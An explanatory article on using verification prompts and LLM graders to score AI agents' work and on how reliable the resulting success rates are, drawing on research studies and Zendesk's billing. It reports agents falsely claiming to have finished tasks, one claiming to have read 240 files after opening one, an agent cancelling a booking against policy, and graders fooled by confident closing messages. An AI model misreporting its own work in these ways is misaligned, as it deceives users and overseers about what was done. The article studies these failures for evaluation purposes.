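# Grading an AI agent's own output with a verification prompt, and how far the resulting success rate can be trusted

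## What a verification prompt is and how a grader can be wrong

A verification prompt is an instruction to a language model to judge whether, or how well, a piece of work meets the requirements of its task. Teams that build AI agents use these prompts to measure how often their agents succeed. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, usually with tools such as a database search or a payment system. The grading model typically returns a number between 0 and 1, and the team reports the share of attempts that score high enough. Often the same model does the work and scores it.

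Here is a short prompt of this kind, for an invented agent that handles refund requests at an online shop:

> Below is a conversation between a customer and our service agent. Did the agent resolve the customer's refund request? Give a score from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), then your reason in one sentence.

A plausible reply is: "0.9. The agent found the order, apologised for the delay and confirmed that the $42 refund is on its way."

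Even if that reply describes the conversation correctly, it could be wrong about the refund, because the messages would look the same if the call to the payment system had failed and the agent had told the customer it succeeded. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript (the full record of an attempt) from the outcome (the state of the system afterwards). For example, a transcript can end with "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

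A run is one attempt by the agent at one task, from instruction to final output. The grader is the model that rates the run. The pass mark is the lowest score that counts as a success, so the reply above passes if the pass mark is 0.8. Scoring scales and pass marks vary. OpenAI's *Graders*, which documents a feature the company is phasing out, shows a grader with a range of 0 to 1 and a pass threshold of 0.5. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), the grader picks from eleven values between 0.0 and 1.0, and anything above 0.5 counts as correct. Strands Agents' *Goal success rate evaluator*, part of a toolkit for building agents, allows only 1.0 or 0.0. AWS's *Understanding results and output* describes a built-in "GoalSuccessRate" grader whose headline figure is the mean score, not the share of runs that pass.

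The refund agent is the running example. Its grader scored 1,000 runs and passed 800. People labelled another 200 runs as successes or failures, and the same grader scored those too.

### Four ways to arrange the grading

The same question can reach a grader in four ways:

| Arrangement | Who gives the score | What the grader has in front of it |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | The agent | Its work so far; it writes the final output and the score in one message |
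| Next turn | The agent | The whole conversation in which it did the work, followed by the question |
| Fresh context | The same model in a new conversation | The work as material to review, without the history of producing it |
| Different model | Another model in a new conversation | The work as material to review |

Only same-reply and next-turn grading are self-grading in the strict sense, because the agent rates its work within the same conversation. A fresh context removes that history, but the same model still does the rating, with the same gaps in knowledge. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for coding agents. One agent wrote a patch, and a second agent built on the same model, with its own prompt and read-only access to the code, estimated the chance that the patch was correct.

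Where the grading takes place matters because it affects which biases can arise. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compares grading in the same reply, in the next turn and in a fresh context. It uses the term "self-attribution bias" for a model's tendency to rate the same output higher when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier work. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. It does not depend on the conversation, so it can remain in a fresh context.

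### Why teams ask a model

A refund conversation can go well in many ways, so a program can't grade the agent's messages by comparing them with one correct text. Benchmarks instead compare the final state of the database with a correct one prepared in advance for each task. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) points out that a deployed service has no such answer key, so a model reads the transcript and grades it instead.

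People could read the transcripts instead. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, call human evaluation the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly". Anthropic's guide describes similar trade-offs between two kinds of automated grader. Checks written in code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. Model graders can handle free-form output, but their verdicts vary from one call to the next and need to be compared with human ratings.

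In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, with model graders as a complement. A success rate based only on a verification prompt therefore lacks the human evaluation that most of those teams relied on.

### Where the method came from

Researchers had models check their own answers before agents were common. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models answer trivia, arithmetic and programming questions, then showed each model its own answer and asked whether it was (A) True or (B) False. Instead of asking for a written score, they measured the probability that the model assigned to "(A)" as its next piece of text, which they called P(True). For their largest model, answers with P(True) above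 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. The probabilities matched real success rates poorly unless the prompt included worked examples. The team also noted that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible.

A year later, Zheng and colleagues gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). They had GPT-4 judge chatbot answers to 80 open-ended questions, either by comparing two answers or scoring a single answer out of 10. Today's verification prompt closely resembles the single-answer version. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%.

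That result is weaker evidence for trusting model graders than it may seem, though people still cite it for that purpose. The votes were about which of two chatbot answers was better, whereas whether an agent carried out a task is a question of fact, and the text may not show the answer. The same paper includes a small test on ten mathematics questions, in which GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. The count fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately. Current models are far better at mathematics, but lack of skill only partly explains the errors. In one case, GPT-4 could solve the problem when given it alone, but the wrong answer in the grading prompt misled it.

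### Two kinds of error

A pass-or-fail verdict can be wrong in two directions, and a two-by-two table keeps them apart. "Truly" in the table means according to a trusted check, such as a human label or the record in the payment system. For the 200 labelled runs of the refund agent, the invented counts are:

| | Grader passes | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run truly succeeded | 133 | 7 | 140 |
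| Run truly failed | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the grader passes, here 133 of 140, or 95%. Specificity is the share of truly failed runs that the grader rejects, here 33 of 60, or 55%. The other 27 failed runs are false passes, meaning the grader counted them as successes. The agent succeeded in 70% of these runs, but the grader passed 80%.

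The grader agrees with the human labels on 166 of the 200 runs (83%), but it passes almost half of the failed runs. Agreement is high here mainly because most runs succeeded and the grader passes most runs. Sensitivity and specificity are each of little use alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the extreme case of a grader that passes everything, which has 100% sensitivity and zero specificity and produces a 100% success rate whatever the agent did.

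False passes also tend to stay hidden, since a team has little reason to reopen a run that passed. Im describes a real case in which a customer asked an airline agent to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow it to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, the conversation ended politely, and the model grader passed the run. Human annotators confirmed 11 such forbidden changes, and the grader passed 10 or 11 of them depending on the set-up. Adding the policy document to the grader's prompt made no difference.

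Eleven cases is a small sample, but a grader that catches at most one of them has a specificity near zero for that kind of failure. The 55% in the refund example could likewise be an average over kinds of failure that the grader catches at very different rates. For example, it might catch nearly every rude reply but hardly any refunds that broke the rules.

Im also tried a stronger grading model, which passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the policy document it caught all 11, but it also rejected most of the correct runs. Specificity rose but sensitivity fell, and a team that looked only at the forbidden changes would have seen only the improvement.

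Running a grader twice does not expose such errors. Over 2,160 runs, Im's original grader repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's check of the database only 56.2% of the time.

### Calibration and discrimination

Sensitivity and specificity describe pass/fail verdicts. Scores carry more detail and can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities of success match the observed success rates. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures, regardless of their absolute level.

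If a grader gives 0.9 to each of ten runs, nine successes and one failure, its calibration is perfect because the average score equals the success rate. But since every run has the same score, nobody could use the scores to find the failure. A grader that gives each success 0.3 and the failure 0.2 separates them without a mistake, but with a pass mark of 0.8 it would yield a success rate of zero.

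The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The grader that always gives 0.9 has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than random guessing, while the grader with the low scores has an AUROC of 1.

Expected calibration error sorts runs into groups by score, takes the gap in each group between the average score and the share that succeeded, and averages those gaps in proportion to group size:

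ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success share in group b − average score in group b|

n_b is the number of runs in group b, and N is the total number of runs. The constant 0.9 gives an error of 0. For the low scorer, the nine successes have a gap of 0.7 and the one failure has a gap of 0.2, so the error is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

A team that wants only an overall success rate can accept weak discrimination if the average score is right, but a team that wants to send doubtful runs to a person needs scores that separate good runs from bad ones. Poor calibration is easier to fix than weak discrimination, because someone with enough labelled runs can map the old scores onto better ones. Kaddour and colleagues did this for ratings that GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, gave to patches for 100 programming tasks, and the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The original ratings had an AUROC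 of 0.58 (95% interval 0.46 to 0.70), which rescaling doesn't change if it keeps the scores in the same order. The rescaled scores had about the right average but still carried little information about which patches worked.

### Why a score of 0.8 is not an 80% chance

P(True) is at least based on a probability inside the model. A verification prompt has the model write a score as digits, and nothing in that process ties the score to how often the agent succeeds. The score may not even represent a probability. For example, the sample prompt in OpenAI's documentation asks for 0.5 when an answer and its reference are "somewhat similar in meaning", which is a degree of similarity. The prompt at the start of this section doesn't specify what the score measures, so for the refund agent, 0.8 could mean that the customer got most of the money back or that the full refund probably went through.

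Asking a model how confident it is does not reliably show whether its answer is right. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer test questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right on 85% of those questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 on 68% of all questions, and was right on 79% of those.

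These were short questions that the models mostly answered correctly. On the harder programming tasks that Kaddour and colleagues used, when the slightly older Gemini 3 Pro estimated a chance of success near 100%, the actual success rate was about 20%. The models and prompts differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the two results make it unlikely that a given score corresponds to the same success rate on every task. For the refund agent, the only way to learn what success rate a score of 0.8 corresponds to is to collect runs that scored 0.8 and count how many succeeded.

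A grader may also score the same output differently on a second try. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 grading models scored each response ten times, with a setting that lets the output vary. At least one rating in five differed from the grader's most common score for that response. The scores also clustered near the top of the scale, where teams tend to set the pass mark. If the pass mark is 0.8, a shift from 0.7 to 0.8 turns a failed run into a success.

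## How scores become a reported success rate

The refund agent's grader gave its 1,000 runs these scores:

| Score | Runs | Runs × score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 180 | 180 |
| 0.95 | 250 | 237.5 |
| 0.9 | 290 | 261 |
| 0.8 | 130 | 104 |
| Below 0.8 (0.5 on average) | 150 | 75 |
| Total | 1,000 | 857.5 |

### Mean score and share of passes

The team could truthfully report either the mean score or the share of runs that pass. The mean is 857.5 divided by 1,000, or 0.86. If the team sets the pass mark at 0.9, the 720 runs in the top three rows pass, for a success rate of 72%.

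The two differ because near misses raise the mean but not the pass share. If every run scored 0.86, the mean would be 0.86 and the pass share would be zero. If 860 runs scored 1 and the other 140 scored 0, the mean would still be 0.86, but the pass share would be 86%. The two figures are guaranteed to match only when the grader can give no scores other than 0 and 1. The pass share also depends on the pass mark (a mark of 0.8 would give 85%), so a success rate means little unless the team states the mark.

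Letta's *Understanding results*, which documents a testing tool for agents, includes a sample output with both an average score and a pass rate. The three runs average 0.83, and two of them pass. The test as a whole passes because it requires only an average score of at least 0.75.

A grader can also return a pass-or-fail verdict alongside the score. The refund agent's grader does this, and it passed 800 runs, including all 720 that scored 0.9 or more and 80 of the 130 that scored 0.8. The 95% sensitivity and 55% specificity measured on the human-labelled sample are for this verdict, so they don't apply to the 72%, which comes from a stricter rule.

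Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a grader of this kind for an agent that searches many sources and writes up an answer. The prompt covered five criteria:

- whether the claims matched the sources
- whether the cited sources supported the claims
- whether the answer covered everything requested
- whether the agent preferred primary sources
- whether it used its tools sensibly

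The company tried several graders for the separate components, but found that a single call with a single prompt, returning scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass-fail grade, was the most consistent and the closest to human judgement. The post gives no agreement figures, so a reader can't tell whether the grader matched people on 95% of answers or 75%, or how much worse the alternatives did.

Anthropic started with about 20 test queries, reasoning that early changes to an agent have large effects, such as raising the success rate from 30% to 80%. Twenty queries are enough to detect a change that large, but far too few to measure a success rate precisely. If an agent passes 16 out of 20, its success rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 92%, and that interval doesn't account for grader errors. People who tried the agent noticed that it kept choosing content farms (sites built to rank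 high in search results) over better sources that ranked lower.

For the refund agent, neither the mean score of 0.86 nor the 72% pass rate is yet a true success rate. The mean would estimate the success rate only if the scores were well calibrated, which nobody has shown. The pass rate is close to the 70% success rate in the human-labelled sample, but that could be luck, because false passes and wrongly rejected successes partly cancel out.

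Both figures also depend on what the grader read in the conversation. In an example refund task, Anthropic adds a check that the refund is marked "processed" and the ticket "resolved". It describes three ways to combine such checks: require every grader to pass, require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or mix the two. A weighted total is a poor choice for refunds if an agent can earn enough points for politeness to pass without issuing the refund.

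### Which runs count

The 1,000 scores cover only the runs that received a score. Suppose the agent had started 1,100 runs. In 60 of the others the customer left before the agent had finished, in 30 the agent crashed, and in 10 the call to the grader timed out. The 720 passes then give four different success rates:

| Runs in the denominator | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scored runs only | 1,000 | 72.0% |
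| Scored runs and crashes | 1,030 | 69.9% |
| Scored runs, crashes and abandoned runs | 1,090 | 66.1% |
| All runs started | 1,100 | 65.5% |

Letta reports two averages to handle runs that end in an error. One leaves those runs out, and the other scores them 0.0. Both treat agent crashes and grading failures alike, even though a grading failure doesn't show whether the agent succeeded. It makes more sense to count the 30 crashes as failures and regrade the 10 unscored runs. If the grader times out mostly on long conversations, and those are the difficult ones, leaving out the unscored runs inflates the success rate.

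Abandoned runs are harder to classify. A customer may leave because the agent was slow, or because the refund had already arrived. Dropping all 60 raises the success rate of an agent that drives people away, while counting them all as failures penalizes the agent for customers who no longer needed help. A team can report these runs on a separate line, or label a sample to see which explanation is more common.

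When an agent attempts the same task several times, the success rate also depends on how the attempts are counted. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If the refund agent had a true 72% chance of success on every request, pass@3 would be 98% and pass^3 would be 37%. An online shop should care more about pass^k, since each customer gets one attempt and expects it to work. "Success over three attempts" could refer to either measure unless the report specifies which.

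### Partly finished work

An agent may complete only some of the steps in a task, and the Strands Agents evaluation toolkit has two graders that treat such runs differently. The goal-success grader gives 1.0 only if the agent achieved everything the user wanted. The other grader, documented in Strands Agents' *Partial Completion Evaluator*, scores how much of the goal the agent achieved and passes any score of 0.5 or higher.

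The documentation for the partial grader uses the request "Find a flight to Paris, book it, and send me a confirmation." Its four example scores are below, next to what the all-or-nothing rule would give:

| What happened | All-or-nothing | Partial completion |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps worked | 1.0, pass | 1.0, pass |
| Booked, but the confirmation email failed | 0.0, fail | 0.8, pass |
| Found flights, but the booking failed | 0.0, fail | 0.4, fail |
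| The search timed out | 0.0, fail | 0.0, fail |

A team could report these four runs as a 25% success rate under all-or-nothing scoring, a 50% success rate under partial-completion scoring with its pass mark, or a mean score of 0.55.

The grading model divides the task into parts and sets how much each part is worth, so partial scores don't match the fraction of steps completed. Two steps out of three earn 0.8 instead of 0.67, and one out of three earns 0.4 instead of 0.33. Unequal weights may be sensible, since a booking matters more than an email, but they could differ from one run to the next.

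All-or-nothing scoring can fail an agent that asks before spending a customer's money, though many customers would want it to ask. In one example from Strands Agents, the agent finds flights and asks whether it should book one, and the run scores 0.0 because no booking took place. A team can replace the grader's inferred goals with written conditions, but the result then depends on the wording. One sample condition for a flight-booking request accepts "a booking confirmation or next steps", so an agent that booked nothing could pass.

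Opik, a tool from Comet, uses a third variant, in which the grader returns a whole number from 0 to 10 and the software divides it by 10. The result measures how fully the agent completed the task. Comet's *Agent task completion* gives the example of an agent that had to extract a company's name, address and tax ID from an invoice but missed the tax ID. The page gives no pass mark, so a team that wants a success rate has to add one.

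This grader often works from a short summary of what happened. In the invoice example, the summary already includes the agent's failure to extract the tax ID, so the grader has little left to detect. If the agent writes the summary itself and leaves out the failure, the grader cannot detect it.

For the refund agent's success rate, all-or-nothing scoring with the payment as a required step is better than partial credit. A run that finds the order, checks the policy and explains the decision would get partial credit for three of the four steps, which would obscure the most important fact, that the customer wasn't paid. Partial scores are useful for finding the step at which runs fail.

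### What an error costs

How accurate the figure has to be depends on what people do with it.

| Use | Cost of a false pass | Cost of rejecting a success |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | The team overlooks a failure | The team looks for a fault that isn't there |
| Release gate | A faulty version reaches customers | A good version waits |
| Signal for the agent to stop | The agent leaves the task unfinished | The agent repeats finished work, perhaps paying a refund twice |
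| Bill | The buyer pays for an unresolved request | The seller gets nothing for a resolved one |

Error matters least on a dashboard, because its readers mainly look for changes. As long as the grader's error rates stay the same, the reported success rate moves in the same direction as the true one, but by less. With the refund grader's pass-or-fail verdict, a true rise from 70% to 80% would appear as a rise from 80% to 85%. At a true rate of 80%, the grader would pass 760 of 800 successes and 90 of 200 failures, which is 850 out of 1,000.

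Teams can use the figure to decide whether to release an agent. By default, the Strands Agents command-line tool reports a failure if any test case fails, which can block an automatic release. A team can instead set a threshold for the overall score, such as the 0.85 in the documentation's sample configuration. A refund agent with a mean score of 0.86 would exceed that threshold even though 28% of its runs missed the pass mark.

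The strict default has the opposite problem. Anthropic recommends a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it did before. Suppose an agent succeeds on all 100 such tests and the grader has a sensitivity of 95%. The grader would wrongly reject about five of them, and if its errors were independent, the chance of all 100 passing would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. A gate that required every test to pass would block almost every good release, and the team would probably learn to ignore it.

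When an agent retries until the grader passes its work, each failed attempt is another chance for a false pass. The refund grader has a specificity of 55%, so if its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of three failed attempts is 1 − 0.55³, or 83%. With unlimited retries, nearly every run eventually ends in a pass, and a success rate based on those final verdicts approaches 100% regardless of how many customers received their refunds.

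### Zendesk's verified resolutions

Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, uses a model's verdict to decide what to charge. In 2024 it announced pricing by outcome, under which the businesses that use its AI agents pay only for issues the agents resolve on their own (Zendesk, 2024). Below, "client" means such a business and "customer" means the person asking it for help.

Zendesk's current rules date from 18 May 2026. Once an AI agent has answered and the customer has made no further request for 72 hours, a language model reads the text of the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. The conversation is labelled a "verified resolution" if it passes and a "contained resolution" if it fails. If a human employee had to finish the job, it is an "assisted escalation". Of the three, only verified resolutions draw on the client's allowance.

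Under Zendesk's *Supplemental Terms*, a client that exceeds its allowance pays the current list price for each further resolution, billed monthly. The client can also cap its usage at the allowance. The waiting period before the check used to vary. For advanced messaging agents, Zendesk's older rules set it at two hours after the first message unless the client chose a longer period.

In a press release, Zendesk (2026) described each resolution it charges for as "independently confirmed by a dedicated AI evaluation model". That model may well be separate from the agent, but the same company supplies the agent, runs the check and sends the bill. Its terms also allow it to leave some resolutions out of the count, and to adjust its methods for doing so "when commercially reasonable". Zendesk's account of the rules gives no error rate for the grader. Clients have reason to want one, because the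 company earns money when the grader passes a failure and loses money when it rejects a success.

The waiting period catches some failures, since a customer with an obvious problem will often write again. It works less well for refunds. A Zendesk marketing article criticises other vendors for counting a conversation as resolved when the agent merely replied that refunds take 5–7 business days. But a refund on that schedule arrives after the 72-hour waiting period ends. If the refund failed without the customer knowing, they would have no reason to complain in that time, so the model could pass the conversation and the client would pay for it.

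Silence can also mean that the customer went elsewhere. In the same article, Zendesk promises that clients never pay for abandoned chats or for the same issue twice. But in its terms, Zendesk warns that it may not recognise an unauthenticated person who switches to another channel, browser or device. It will then count separate interactions, and the client can't base a claim on this. A customer who gives up on the chat and sends an email could therefore leave behind a chat that appears to have ended without a follow-up.

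Zendesk now defines success differently for billing and for its dashboard. Its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) gives the formula for the "automated resolution rate" before and after the change. The numerator used to include only verified resolutions and now also includes contained ones. The denominator is still the total of verified resolutions, contained resolutions, assisted escalations and "unassisted" conversations, in which the agent produced only small talk or system replies.

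Suppose a hypothetical client has 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are verified, 150 contained, 250 escalated and 100 unassisted. Its rate was 50% under the old formula and is 65% under the new one, even though the agent hasn't changed. Zendesk told clients to expect an increase. It also recalculated up to two years of past conversations, so clients can see the jump only by comparing the dashboard with reports they saved before the change.

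The new numerator includes conversations whether they passed or failed the model's check, so the verdict no longer affects the headline rate. A stricter grader would reduce the bill without changing the rate shown on the dashboard. The verified share is more useful to a client that wants to know how many requests its agent resolved, though it still depends on the grader's judgment.

Clients can check some of this themselves. Since May 2026, Zendesk (2026) has offered a table of the resolutions that make up a client's usage, with each one's ticket number, automation type and time. The listed columns don't include the grader's reason, and some conversations have no ticket number if the client has switched off tickets for AI agents. An online shop could use the ticket numbers to check a sample of the refund conversations it paid for against its payment system. It would have to be quick, because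 Zendesk accepts disputes only until the payment is due, or within 30 days of the invoice for clients on immediate payment terms.

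## How often an agent's own verdict on its work is wrong

The refund grader's 27 false passes come from a made-up example, but several research groups have checked real agents' verdicts against tests, databases and logs. Some asked a model for the probability that a piece of work would succeed or had succeeded. Others looked at what the agent claimed when it stopped, which is often the only verdict a user sees.

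### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues collected estimates for 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that require changes to about four files on average. Automated tests determined whether a patch worked. The second agent, which reviewed the finished patches, also gave estimates before the work, when it saw only the task and the code, and during the work, when it saw the steps so far. It couldn't run the tests at any stage.

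| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Mean estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work (95% interval) | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work (95% interval) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |

A team that reported the average of the estimates made after the work as its success rate would have overstated that rate by 34 to 55 percentage points. A pass mark of 0.7 would not have helped much. Across the three models, 72% of the failed patches received an estimate at least that high, so the specificity would have been 28%.

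For all three models, estimates made before the work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures than estimates made afterwards, even though they used less information. With only 100 tasks, none of the differences is statistically significant, so the pattern is only suggestive. One possible explanation is that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the early estimate gave a 45% chance of success because the agent would have to know the exact name of a setting without looking it up. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

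Agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as the work went on, but became no better at identifying the runs that would fail. Opus 4.5's mean estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, by which time it was below the true success rate. The estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within about five points of each other, so a team that stopped runs when the estimate dropped would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

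The advantage of early estimates may not extend to other kinds of work. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight newer models as embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. The models' judgements after the work were more accurate than their forecasts, but the models also became more confident. Their calibration error after the work was still between 9% and 35%, and average confidence exceeded accuracy for all eight.

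### The bug-finding prompt

The standard prompt in the programming study asked the reviewer to estimate the probability that the patch was correct. Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to look for problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier. The standard reviewer saw that the patch added the identifier to the list of fields to fetch, and estimated an 85% chance that it was correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and estimated 25%.

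The extra scrutiny raised the cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52, because the reviewer took 23 steps on average instead of 13. It also reduced the calibration error for all three models (from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, for example) and lowered the share of failed patches with an estimate of at least 0.7 from 72% to 45%.

But when most of the work fails and the estimates are too high, anything that lowers them improves calibration, even if it adds no information. To check for this, the team compared how far the new prompt lowered the estimates for working patches and for failed ones:

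| | Drop for working patches | Drop for failed patches | AUROC, standard → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered all estimates by about the same amount. Rescaling the standard estimates, as described earlier, gave far better calibration without the longer review. For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failed patches, which suggests that the reviewers found real faults. The evidence is weak because neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Opus).

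The refund team could easily mistake the first effect for the second. If a bug-finding prompt lowered every score by 0.11, the mean would fall from 0.86 to 0.75, much closer to the 70% success rate in the human-labelled sample. The grader would seem more accurate but would be no better at finding the customers who weren't paid. To tell the two effects apart, the team would have to compare the drop on labelled successes with the drop on labelled failures.

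In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini overestimated the success of each other's patches as well as their own, so self-preference doesn't explain the overconfidence. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT-5.2-Codex's 91%. Some of these gaps may reflect differences in patch quality, since GPT-5.2-Codex solved more of the 100 tasks than Gemini did.

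### Three ways to count false claims

Most agents don't give a probability when they stop. They say that they have finished, and researchers who count how often this is false divide by different totals. The refund grader's 27 false passes show how much that matters:

- They are 45% of the 60 failed runs.
- They are 17% of the 160 runs that passed.
- They are 14% of all 200 runs.

The share of failures that the grader passes (45%) is 1 minus its specificity. The share of passes that are false (17%) is the probability that someone who reads "your refund is on its way" is reading something untrue, and it depends heavily on how often the agent fails. If the refund agent succeeded on only 20% of requests and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 65% of its passes would be false.

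### Claims checked against the system

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a run a "false success" when the agent claims to have completed the task but the state of the system shows that it hasn't.

The larger of the paper's two datasets comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Eight models produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by their closing messages. The agent claimed success in 616 of them (36%) and admitted failure or handed over to a person in 753 (44%). The rest were unclear. The 616 false claims make up 6% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false.

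The 36% is an average, and the share varies widely by task and model. False successes made up nearly half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also check the state of the system. The customer's ability to check may discourage false claims, but telecom is the only domain that allows it and had just 15 cases. Across models, the share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

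Advani identified claims of success by searching for phrases such as "successfully" and "has been". A human check of 200 failures agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But the search doesn't establish that the matched statement was false. In the airline case that Im describes, the agent did cancel the reservation, so "Your reservation has been cancelled" would be accurate. The method would still count it as a false success because the cancellation broke the rules.

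The second dataset avoids this problem. In AppWorld, agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, and some record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. That figure excludes two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished. The agents used old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

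The AppWorld agents claimed success 2,014 times, and 71% of those claims were false, about ten times the share in tau2-bench. The share of failed runs that the agents reported as successes was only about twice as high. Most of the difference is because the AppWorld agents failed more often. They failed about three quarters of the runs in which they recorded a status, while the tau2-bench agents failed 18% of theirs.

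A separate grader often misses these failures too. Advani had five models judge tau2-bench runs with several prompts, including one that gave the full task specification and the expected actions. No combination of model and prompt separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65.

Confident wording is part of the reason. Three of the graders were much more likely to accept runs with a confident closing message than runs in which the agent admitted failure. This is weak evidence on its own, because an admission of failure is a good sign that the run failed. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which only the closing message was changed, from admitting failure to claiming success. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs. Removing the closing message raised the best grader's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the graders were also missing errors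 in the rest of the conversation.

### Browser tasks with deliberate faults

The system an agent uses can also mislead it. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 tasks on copies of seven kinds of website, including an online shop and an email service. Each task ran once on a normal site and once on a site with a deliberate fault, such as a delay, a decoy or a false "Saved" message. A careful user could notice each fault and work around it. A run passed only if the site's records ended in the right state.

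Six agents that read pages as text often declared runs on the disturbed sites finished when they had failed. The share of declared-finished runs that had failed ranged from 54% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 85% for GPT-5.4-mini. This measure is closest to the share of claimed successes that are false, but not identical, because an agent can declare a run finished without claiming success.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary websites, because the faults were added to cause failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 72% of the tasks on the normal sites and 45% on the disturbed ones. The faults affected people less than agents. The human pass rate on the first attempt fell by 10 points on a subset of 140 tasks, while the pass rates of the six agents fell by 18 to 28 points on the full set.

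In a task much like the refund example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to the online shop. It submitted the return and received a forged reply that the request had succeeded, though nothing had changed on the server. It declared the task finished at the fifth step without checking the order's status. On the normal site, the same agent completed the return. The six agents received forged replies of this kind in 504 of their 3,114 disturbed runs, and 70% of those 504 runs failed.

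### Claims checked against the agent's own log

The agent in the forged-reply case had some evidence of success, but agents also claim to have done work that their own logs show they didn't do. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five long but feasible file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. The prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review and put no pressure on it to hide anything.

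The test of whether an agent had read a file was lenient. A file counted if a single line unique to it appeared in the agent's tool results. Even so, agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). A grading model then compared the agent's final message and report with the list of files it had opened:

| Final report | Runs | Share of incomplete runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
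| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 53% | 36% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 28% | 19% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 20% | 13% |

Since only 366 runs touched every file, at least 53% of all claims of a complete review were false.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of 240 files containing mathematical proofs. It missed all three errors the researchers had planted, but reported that it had read all 240 files in full. Other reports contained no false statements but were still misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. A grader that checked each statement separately could pass that report.

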